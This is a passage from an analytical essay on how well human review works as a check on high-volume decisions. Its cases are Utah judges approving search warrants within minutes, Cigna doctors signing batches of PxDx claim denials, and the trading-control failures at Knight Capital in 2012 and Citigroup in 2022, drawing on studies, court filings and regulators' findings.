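Times are in minutes and seconds. They tend to overstate how long judges spent reading, because the clock runs whenever the file is open, even while the judge is changing the warrant. Some judges also reported that the software kicked them out in the middle of a review, which would make the times too short if it restarted the clock. The researchers found no evidence that it did, but acknowledge that they probably would not have seen it.

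Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. These figures exclude applications that officers withdrew. Including them lowers the rates to 90% and 97%, as Máximo Langer notes in his review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Most applications that failed at first were therefore approved later. The judge may have made the officer fix a problem, or the officer may have found another judge. Several officers told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty, and one application was submitted 17 times.

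Rejections took more than twice as long as approvals, even though a judge can in principle stop reading on finding that an essential element is missing. The researchers infer that judges open an application expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal. So judges do spend longer on some applications, but only when a problem is visible at a glance.

Most judges had a median review time of two to four minutes. Twenty had medians of two minutes or less, and a few had medians of around one minute. In the most extreme cases, a judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest colleague in the same district. Reviews were about 13 seconds shorter for each additional year a judge had served. Judges who had been criminal defence lawyers were on average more than two minutes faster than the others, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that these judges may know better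 where warrants go wrong, but the data can't show whether that is the cause.

### Whether the applications were simply good

A high approval rate may only mean that the applications deserved approval. Probable cause is a low standard. When researchers asked 166 American judges in 1982 how certain one must be to meet it, the average answer was about 45%. Officers learn what judges accept and have little to gain from applications that fail, and prosecutors screen some applications before judges see them. An approval rate of 93% means that judges rejected seven applications in 100. If seven were bad, the judges could have caught them all, but if 20 were bad, they caught at most 35% of them.

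De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that good applications explain much of the result, but argue that hurried reading also plays a part. They expected longer affidavits to take longer to review, but the correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.066 when they counted only the words that set out the facts of the case. De Figueiredo says in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this suggests "a perfunctory reading".

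The correlation probably understates the link between an affidavit's length and its review time. A few extreme values can distort a correlation, and the data include approvals that took up to 43 hours, presumably because a judge left the file open. In the study's regression, which controls for the judge, the district and the type of case, an extra 600 words adds about a minute. Types of case with longer affidavits also take longer to review. Motor-vehicle affidavits had a median of 659 words and took 1:58, while those about vice and morals had a median of 1,416 words and took 3:49. Judges may spend longer on vice cases for other reasons, but the figures don't suggest that they ignore length.

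The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds, long enough for a judge to read the facts in the median affidavit but not the whole document. That affidavit has 979 words. About 465 of them state the facts, and the rest are standard wording and the officer's credentials. An average adult, reading 238 words a minute, would need just over four minutes for the whole document and less than two for the facts.

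The fastest approvals are much harder to defend. Leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions, the researchers found 1,863 applications that judges approved within a minute. These were about as long as the others, with a median of 1,008 words, and the median review took 43 seconds. A judge reading only the facts would have needed to cover about 610 words a minute, roughly the speed at which people can scan a page for a particular word. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search on an application with nearly 2,700 words of dense facts.

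The researchers also looked for errors in approved warrants. They read a random sample of 231 and found most justified, but several had little or no basis for probable cause. One allowed police to take DNA from two people after officers found a stolen gun under a car seat, with no explanation of what the DNA would show. Another covered everyone living in a house, although the evidence pointed to one internet subscriber. Among 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, one took the judge 39 seconds. It authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector, but did not identify the phone's owner or location.

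These examples show that bad applications get through, but not what share of them judges catch. The researchers don't report how many warrants should have failed, and they couldn't read the rejected applications because the state doesn't keep them. They also didn't compare error rates between fast and slow reviews, so we can't tell how many errors a longer review would have prevented. A direct test would add known bad applications to the real ones, as researchers have done with planted commands for software developers.

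Differences between judges are another reason to doubt that good applications fully explain the high approval rates. Some judges approved nearly 100% of applications, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. If their applications were of similar quality, either the strict judges were rejecting good ones or the lenient judges were approving bad ones. If officers waited for a lenient judge, the lenient judges' applications would be worse on average, yet those judges rejected almost none. However, the researchers had to infer from duty rosters which judge had rejected each application, and could do so in only six of the eight districts.

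A judge who has only the affidavit may not detect a plausible lie, however long the review takes. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in a raid on her home. The judge who approved the warrant reportedly signed five of the same kind in 12 minutes. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, later investigations also found that the officers who applied for the warrant had lied under oath.

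### The courts' answer

Utah's courts have disputed the importance of review times since journalists first reported them. In 2019, the assistant state court administrator, Michael Drechsel, told The Salt Lake Tribune that the right question was whether judges approved searches without probable cause, and that the courts hadn't seen this happen. Judge Todd Shaughnessy gave several innocent reasons for quick reviews. An officer may have phoned the judge beforehand to discuss the case. Drink-driving applications are simple. A large investigation can produce as many as 70 affidavits that differ by only a sentence or two, so he skips to the new part.

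The later study tested most of these explanations. Excluding drink-driving cases raises the median approval time from 2:50 to 3:11, and excluding resubmissions raises it to 2:53. Excluding applications that closely resemble another one lowers it to 2:38. Simple and repetitive cases therefore account for some fast approvals but hardly change the median. The timestamps don't show phone calls, but judges told the researchers that they rarely spoke to the officer first.

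Steven Burton of the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers replied to the courts that a judge who doesn't read an application carefully can be right only by chance. The Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank, found in its own count that 13% of one year's approvals took less than a minute. The association and the institute wanted a law requiring judges to mark or write down what established probable cause. Shaughnessy called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem".

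The Utah Judiciary responded to the study in a statement that appears in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It said it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make the corrections. Its own data put the average review at about 12 minutes, which could be true even if the median is three. For example, five reviews of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 minutes have a median of three minutes and a mean of 12. In the study's data, the mean is nearly 23 minutes, or nine once the researchers remove 17 reviews of more than 60 hours. A mean of 12 minutes is therefore a poor guide to how long a judge usually takes.

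The courts also point to a later safeguard, which is that a defendant can ask the trial judge to throw out evidence from an improper search, but these requests seldom succeed. In a study of 7,500 cases in three other states, defendants got physical evidence excluded in 0.69% of them. Blanch had seen two challenges to probable cause in six years on the bench. Burton told The Salt Lake Tribune that he worried more about people whose homes the police search without finding anything, because their cases never reach a court. Judges don't routinely learn the results of the searches they approve, so a judge who approves warrants too readily may never find out.

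## Doctors signing batches of insurance denials at Cigna

At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, software picks out claims to refuse, and company doctors sign the refusals in batches. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained for *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). The judges in Utah typically spent about three minutes on an application that a police officer had written. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and most of what the two news organisations concluded from it.

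### How the system works

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It handles bills for treatment that patients have already had. Each bill has a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis. The software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of those for which it considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, the software pays the claim and nobody at Cigna looks at it. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told the reporters that medical directors signed these denials electronically, many at a time, without seeing any patient records. The patient then receives a letter, signed by the medical director, saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

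Cigna needs a doctor's signature because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system said his team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved it.

PxDx is rule-based software that compares codes with a list people wrote, and it doesn't learn from data. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described it as "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Cigna is right that it isn't AI, but looking up codes in a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The medical director is still a human in the loop, as someone approving an AI's recommendation would be.

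### 100 hours of review instead of 50,000

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each, which is two months of full-time work for about 150 doctors.

Three medical directors denied at least 264,000 claims in January and February of that year. One of them denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours, or one working week, at the average speed. Reviewing each of those claims for ten minutes would have taken that doctor ten years.

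A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace, saying "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," which is a fifth of a second per claim. An adult reading at normal speed gets through fewer than five words even in 1.2 seconds.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give another. It says that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. If the true average were ten times as long, the 300,000 reviews would still have taken only 1,000 hours.

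If every claim in a batch had the same procedure and the same mismatch, a doctor could read the policy once and check the batch quickly. But this would only confirm that the software had applied the list correctly, which software does reliably. The doctor would have to open a patient's file to find out whether the list was wrong for that patient.

### Denials that used to cost too much

PxDx let Cigna refuse claims that it used to pay because reviewing them cost too much. Under the older process, a clerk entered the claim, a nurse screened it and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests themselves. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed PxDx, said that Cigna had found it cheaper to pay such claims than to review them. The cost of human review therefore limited how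 many claims Cigna refused, until PxDx reduced the doctor's time on each refusal to a moment.

Cigna saved money by using less of the doctors' time, not by reaching decisions sooner. The patients had already been treated, so taking another week to refuse a claim would have cost Cigna very little.

In 2014, Cigna was paying for every autonomic nervous system test, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes, without looking at the patient's file. In an internal presentation, company officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, although the officials acknowledged in the presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience" and might raise patients' costs.

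At $300 per denial, the old process would have cost $5.3 million a year, more than twice the saving. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, a ten-minute doctor's review alone would have cost about $600,000 for the same claims, a quarter of the saving. On these assumptions, Cigna could have paid for a short but real review and still saved money. Muney objected that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and would add to the cost of medicine.

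### Cigna's reply

Cigna answered the article with an eight-point rebuttal. The company says PxDx speeds up payments to doctors and applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. Its policies cover these only for certain diagnoses, although more than 200 diagnosis codes qualify for a vitamin D test. According to Cigna, the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Cigna argues that the review does not deny anyone care, because it takes place after treatment. It adds that most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them for the refused amount. A doctor can appeal a refused claim or resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also says other insurers and the federal agency that runs Medicare use similar processes. It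 says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose health plans it administers.

Several of these points make the harm smaller than one would expect from the number of denials. An unpaid bill for a blood test is much less serious than a refused operation, and a doctor who entered the wrong code can correct it. If the 94% figure also held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came out of about five million claims. But some patients do have to pay, as predicted in the presentation on the nerve test. The comparison with Medicare is also disputed. ProPublica reports that Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds. Muney said that PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and was certain that it had helped Cigna's profits.

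Cigna's better argument is that its experts make the medical judgment earlier, when they review the research and write the coverage policy. The list then works as a pre-set limit, and a doctor who studied each claim would mostly repeat judgments already made in the policy. This is a reasonable way to handle the automatic payments but a weaker defence of the denials, because state laws require a doctor's review so that someone can notice when a general policy doesn't suit a particular patient. Two former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the claims they received for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

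### How many of the denials were wrong

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. In autumn 2021 a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, and Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have shown one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The first doctor probably signed the refusal in about a second, and most of the delay came while van Terheyden contested it. But a longer first review might not have helped him, since the second doctor cited his records and still upheld the refusal.

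Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong, so the doctors' catch rate is unknown. Appeals are little help in estimating it, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If 15,000 of 300,000 denials were appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, only 4% of the denials would be overturned, and nobody would know how many of the 285,000 that weren't appealed were wrong.

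The 80% in this example is a real figure, but it comes from a different process. In May 2023, ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee had written to Cigna about its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the federal Medicare programme. Members appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were reversed. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) says the letter referred to appeals against PxDx decisions, but PxDx reviews bills only after treatment.

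The 90% reversal rate that some accounts give for Cigna appears to come from a case against another insurer. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the claimed 90% error rate concerns UnitedHealth and a program called nH Predict.

### The productivity dashboard

Cigna also measured how quickly its doctors worked on more serious cases. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. Many were requests to approve surgery, expensive drugs or other treatment in advance, so a wrong denial could keep a patient from getting care.

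Every month, Cigna sent more than 70 medical directors a spreadsheet that showed how many cases each had handled. It also listed a "handle time" for each type of case, which in early 2022 was four minutes for an advance approval and four and a half for a decision about a hospital discharge. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, but Day and others understood them as maximums.

The spreadsheet also gave each doctor a percentage that worked like a productivity score. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the number, but Rucker and Armstrong found a formula that reproduced it for 87% of the doctors:

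score = (cases decided × handle time) / hours worked

Cigna counts each advance approval as four minutes of work, so a doctor who takes six minutes over each scores 67%, and one who takes eight scores 50%. In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job if she failed.

The score doesn't depend on whether the decisions are right. Day asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but said nobody would tell her. She had found serious mistakes in the files that nurses prepared. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Another recommended refusing a neck scan, when the injury was to the hip and the patient needed the scan. A doctor who read only the nurse's recommendation would have missed both mistakes.

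Day and another former medical director said colleagues used the phrase "click and close" for quickly pasting in the refusal a nurse had drafted and moving on. Cigna replied that it had never heard the phrase and does not let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It also argued that pressure to work fast would not favour denials, since approving everything would be quicker still. The other former director said denying was quicker, because the nurses had already written the text for a denial. Where that is true, a time target pushes doctors towards whichever answer has already been drafted.

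Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, the reporters' copy was inaccurate, and handle times did not affect doctors' pay. But Day's manager had told her in a 2019 email that case volume was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Day retired in 2022, and Cigna later said it was "reassessing" its use of the dashboard. Her account concerns individual files, so it doesn't show that the same pressure caused the 1.2-second reviews, although the spreadsheet also counted each doctor's PxDx cases.

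### Whether a signature counts as a doctor's decision

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that both their health plans and state law required a decision by a medical director. Under California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. Cigna replied that it complied with the plans and the law because its doctors used PxDx to review claims and then approved or denied them.

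In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that defence in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The court held that Cigna's reading of its plans, which in effect let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plans' plain language. On the state law, it reasoned that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. The court has not found that the reviews were that short, because at this stage of a lawsuit it has to assume that the patients' allegations are true.

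The court also held that insurers are likely to pay more claims when a clinician must decide them. This fits the history of PxDx, since Cigna had paid many of these claims when refusing them took more work.

Cigna won on other points. The court dismissed the patients' demand for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatments. It also dismissed the remaining claims of three of the six patients. Cigna (2024) had submitted a company doctor's statement that those three patients' bills never went through PxDx, and the three offered no evidence against it. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm but admits using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

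The case has not reached trial. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), from August, names two remaining plaintiffs and records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The lawyers are sharing witness interviews with a similar suit against Cigna in Connecticut. *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists the California case alongside suits against UnitedHealth and Humana.

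California's insurance department coordinated an investigation with other states, and the federal Labor Department was still examining such practices in April 2024. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with a state law that requires them to be objective and flexible. The California provision specifies who may refuse a claim but not how long they must spend on it, which is why the disputed review time matters so much to the lawsuit.

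## Oversight of high-speed trading at Knight Capital and Citigroup

At Cigna, a doctor still signed every refusal, even if the signature took about a second. Firms that trade shares at high speed no longer approve individual orders, and rely instead on pre-set limits and on staff who watch the results and can stop the system. Regulators have reconstructed two accidents in detail, one at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 and one at Citigroup's London business in 2022. In both, the software's limits performed very differently from the people watching.

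### Why nobody approves each order

In high-frequency trading, programs read market prices and decide what to buy or sell, how much, at what price and on which exchange. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) cites an estimate that trading by algorithm grew from 30% of US share volume in 2005 to about 70% in 2009. Speed matters because prices go out of date. If a firm offers shares at $20.00 and the market rises to $20.05 before the firm withdraws the offer, a faster rival can buy at the old price. Firms therefore measure delay in millionths of a second and place their computers beside the exchange's, since every 100 miles of distance adds about a thousandth of a second. A person who takes one second to approve an order adds about as much delay as 100,000 miles of distance.

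The number of orders would rule out individual approval even if delay didn't matter. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading in the United States, notes that programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second. At the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each claim, one reviewer would need 20 minutes to approve 1,000 orders. Keeping up would take 1,200 reviewers working without a pause.

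Firms replaced this approval with pre-set limits on the price and size of each order and on their total exposure, the value of all the trades on which they could lose money. Exchanges added circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading in a share after a sharp price move. The American "limit up-limit down" system also prevents trades at prices too far from recent ones. Staff monitor the trading and can switch a system off.

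People no longer slow down each order, but their reaction time determines how long a fault can continue. The SEC gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The Chicago Fed describes an American firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realise it was insolvent. An automatic limit on the firm's exposure could prevent a failure that fast, but a person watching a screen could not be relied on to do so.

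### What the Market Access Rule requires

By 2010, competition for speed had begun to weaken the automatic checks too. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks, which traders called "naked" access. Customers wanted it because the checks slowed their orders. The futures broker MF Global had removed some trading limits for the same reason, and lost $141.5 million in February 2008 when a rogue trader took advantage of this.

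The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar electronic market, whether for themselves or for customers. Their systems must block any order that would take a customer past a pre-set credit limit, or the firm past a pre-set limit on its own capital. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is unreasonable or because they duplicate earlier orders. One of the SEC's examples is a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000.

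The rule also requires firms to block orders that would break other trading rules, restrict who can use their systems, and send immediate reports of completed trades to their surveillance staff. The broker must control the checks itself and can't leave them to the customer whose orders they screen. It must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

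According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a firm's software must reject an excessive order before it reaches the market. The firm may not send the order and then try to cancel it quickly. A person may check the order only if no electronic system helps carry out the trade, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person. The rule in effect forbids firms to rely on a human decision for electronic trades, whereas most of the rules in other fields require one.

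The rule lets each firm set its own limits. A firm may also raise a limit after its software starts blocking orders, if it follows its procedures and records the reason. Because every broker must run checks, none can gain speed by dropping them altogether, although the Chicago Fed warned that traders might move to countries with looser controls.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

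Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. An old function in the program, called Power Peg, counted the shares bought as it sent these smaller orders, and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

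In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg. It reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code onto Knight's servers over several days but missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

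The first signs of trouble came at 8:01 on the morning of the launch, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, which named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. A few minutes spent on any one of them before trading began might have prevented the accident.

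Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders with the reused setting switched on, which activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second, involving 397 million shares. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and in other stocks it had sold $3.15 billion more than it owned. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

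### The missing limit and the slow response

Most of Knight's limits applied before an order reached SMARS. The 212 customer orders were genuine and rightly passed those limits. SMARS then mistakenly turned them into millions of other orders, and Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Another limit stopped SMARS from trading at prices more than 9.5% away from the market. It didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened, and it wouldn't have stopped large numbers of orders at ordinary prices anyway.

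Knight also had no firm-wide exposure limit that would automatically stop new orders. Its unexplained trades collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. The unwanted purchases and sales added up to $6.65 billion. If they accumulated at an even pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second. At that pace, an enforced firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped the trading in less than three and a half minutes. If the loss had shrunk in the same proportion, Knight would have lost about $35 million.

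Senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes was spent finding out what was wrong. Their monitoring program gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy. The account mixed trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the position came from.

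Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a natural step on launch day. But those servers still held the old Power Peg code, and new customer orders now activated it there too. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They could have disconnected SMARS knowing only that something was badly wrong, which they could see long before they understood the cause.

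Under the Market Access Rule, people approve a firm's controls rather than its individual orders, and Knight's reviews of its controls were weak too. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed an annual certification that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. He didn't notice the mistake, and eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar one. Knight did not find the gap in its controls through these nine sign-offs, and the SEC does not report how long any of the signers spent on the documents.

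Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had more automatic limits than Knight, and they prevented a much larger loss. In its order-entry system, hard blocks stopped orders that exceeded a threshold, and the trader could not override them. Soft blocks gave warnings that the trader could override, so each one was a small approval step with the trader as the human in the loop.

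Two British regulators investigated the accident and fined Citigroup's London business a total of £61.6 million. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account of the accident.

On the morning of a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The tool that traders often used to prepare such orders was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the system. The screen had one field for the value of the order and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders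 worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the amount. But the price feed was down, so the system used a default price of minus 1 to calculate the figure the trader looked at. It displayed minus 58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value of the basket. The mistake fits the definition of automation bias fairly well, since the trader relied on one automated figure while the evidence against it was in view.

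At 8:56 the system displayed a pop-up listing 711 warnings, with only 18 lines visible at a time. Reading the whole list at two seconds a line would have taken about 24 minutes. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list, and chose to override.

One soft block should have warned that the whole basket exceeded $100 million. Because of the missing price data, its message said only that the system couldn't find the total value. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), this message was at the bottom of the list.

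A shorter list might not have stopped the trader. After the first pop-up, the trader clicked "OK" on a second one, a final confirmation that showed the total value of the remaining orders. That value was about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | – | $58 million |
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
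| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Stopped on reaching the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by software after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | – | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, which gave people some time to react. The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, when the firm's risk system showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after the selling began. A leading European share index had meanwhile fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

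### Blocks that held and warnings that didn't

Software that the trader couldn't override stopped $255 billion of the basket before it reached the algorithm, but the two pop-ups didn't stop any orders that the trader could let through. Part of the $255 billion was stopped by luck. The trading system rejected the last $7 billion because of missing data and closed markets, not because it detected a mistake.

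The hard blocks let $196 billion through because they applied to each order separately. Each order could be worth up to $2 billion, so a basket of 349 orders could in principle reach $698 billion without being blocked. Citigroup's New York office had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had no such block. If London had used the New York limit, the software would have cancelled the whole basket, whatever the trader clicked.

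The traders had reasons for ignoring warnings. In an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits that proved important. The trader explained that such pop-ups appeared often because of problems with prices and market data. A trader who usually finds nothing wrong behind a warning soon learns to dismiss it. A 2020 internal audit found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in this system were appropriate, so Citigroup had no check that would have corrected the habit.

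One accident can't show how often warnings fail. Regulators investigate the cases in which a mistake gets through, so their notices contain little about traders who read a pop-up and correct an order. Soft blocks are also useful because some unusual orders are genuine, and a firm that blocked them all would lose business. But warnings work only if traders pay attention to them, and Citigroup's design made them easy to ignore.

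The staff monitoring the trading were no more effective than the pop-ups. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and another desk had taken over eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. Within six seconds, that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. As share prices fell, its staff called other desks and checked the news to find out why. A separate risk team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no answer and followed up four hours later.

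Ignoring the 242 suspended orders did no harm, because they stayed suspended until somebody released them. The other large orders kept trading unless somebody intervened, so the same inattention let the selling continue. When reviewers are likely to be absent or distracted, it matters a great deal what happens if they do nothing.

### How limits fail

Pre-set limits that replace human approval still depend on human judgment. Somebody has to choose the limits, keep them up to date and make sure the software still enforces them, and Citigroup had trouble with all three tasks.

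One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if the price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold for the next two years. On the day of the accident, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA concluded that the old threshold would have suspended more. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within days. It also cut the maximum for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and set a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, which is still more than 60 times the value of the intended sale.

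Traders could change some limits too easily. The PRA found that in just over a year, equity derivatives traders at the firm made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients. They didn't know that they needed a committee's approval for these changes. Only 31 of the changes raised the maximum, but a limit offers little protection if the traders it restrains can change it whenever they like.

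A limit can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup's staff switched off a control that duplicated another, and a software bug switched off several more at the same time, including the one that detected duplicate orders. That May, the system started sending about 600 orders a second for a single share and produced more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem first because the disabled control sent no alerts to Citigroup's own monitors.

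Firms still make similar mistakes. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, reports in its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that some firms set limits too high for their business, can't show how they chose them, or exempt certain kinds of orders. For soft blocks, FINRA recommends that staff write down why they released an order and that a supervisor separately review their reasons. This takes longer than clicking through a warning, but it would apply only to orders that trigger one, and having to give a reason for selling $196 billion of shares would have made a trader think about the amount.

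### When stopping causes harm

Knight's losses seem to support having a kill switch, a control that immediately cuts a program or a whole firm off from the market. The argument against relying on one is that it can leave a trade half finished. In many trades, a firm makes a purchase to protect itself against the risk of a sale, and stopping either one exposes the firm to losses on the other.

The PRA describes a smaller accident at Citigroup in May 2018 that shows how this can happen even without a kill switch. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its maximum size. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares before the close, but they didn't see the rejected sale until afterward. Buying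 without selling pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million even though the exchange's limit had worked as intended.

Cutting off a large firm could also hurt people who had nothing to do with the fault. Customers' orders would go unfilled, and other traders would lose an expected trading partner. The disruption would be serious for a firm with Knight's share of the market. Restarting carries risks too. A 2018 audit at Citigroup warned that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave it unable to monitor the use of kill switches and the return to normal business.

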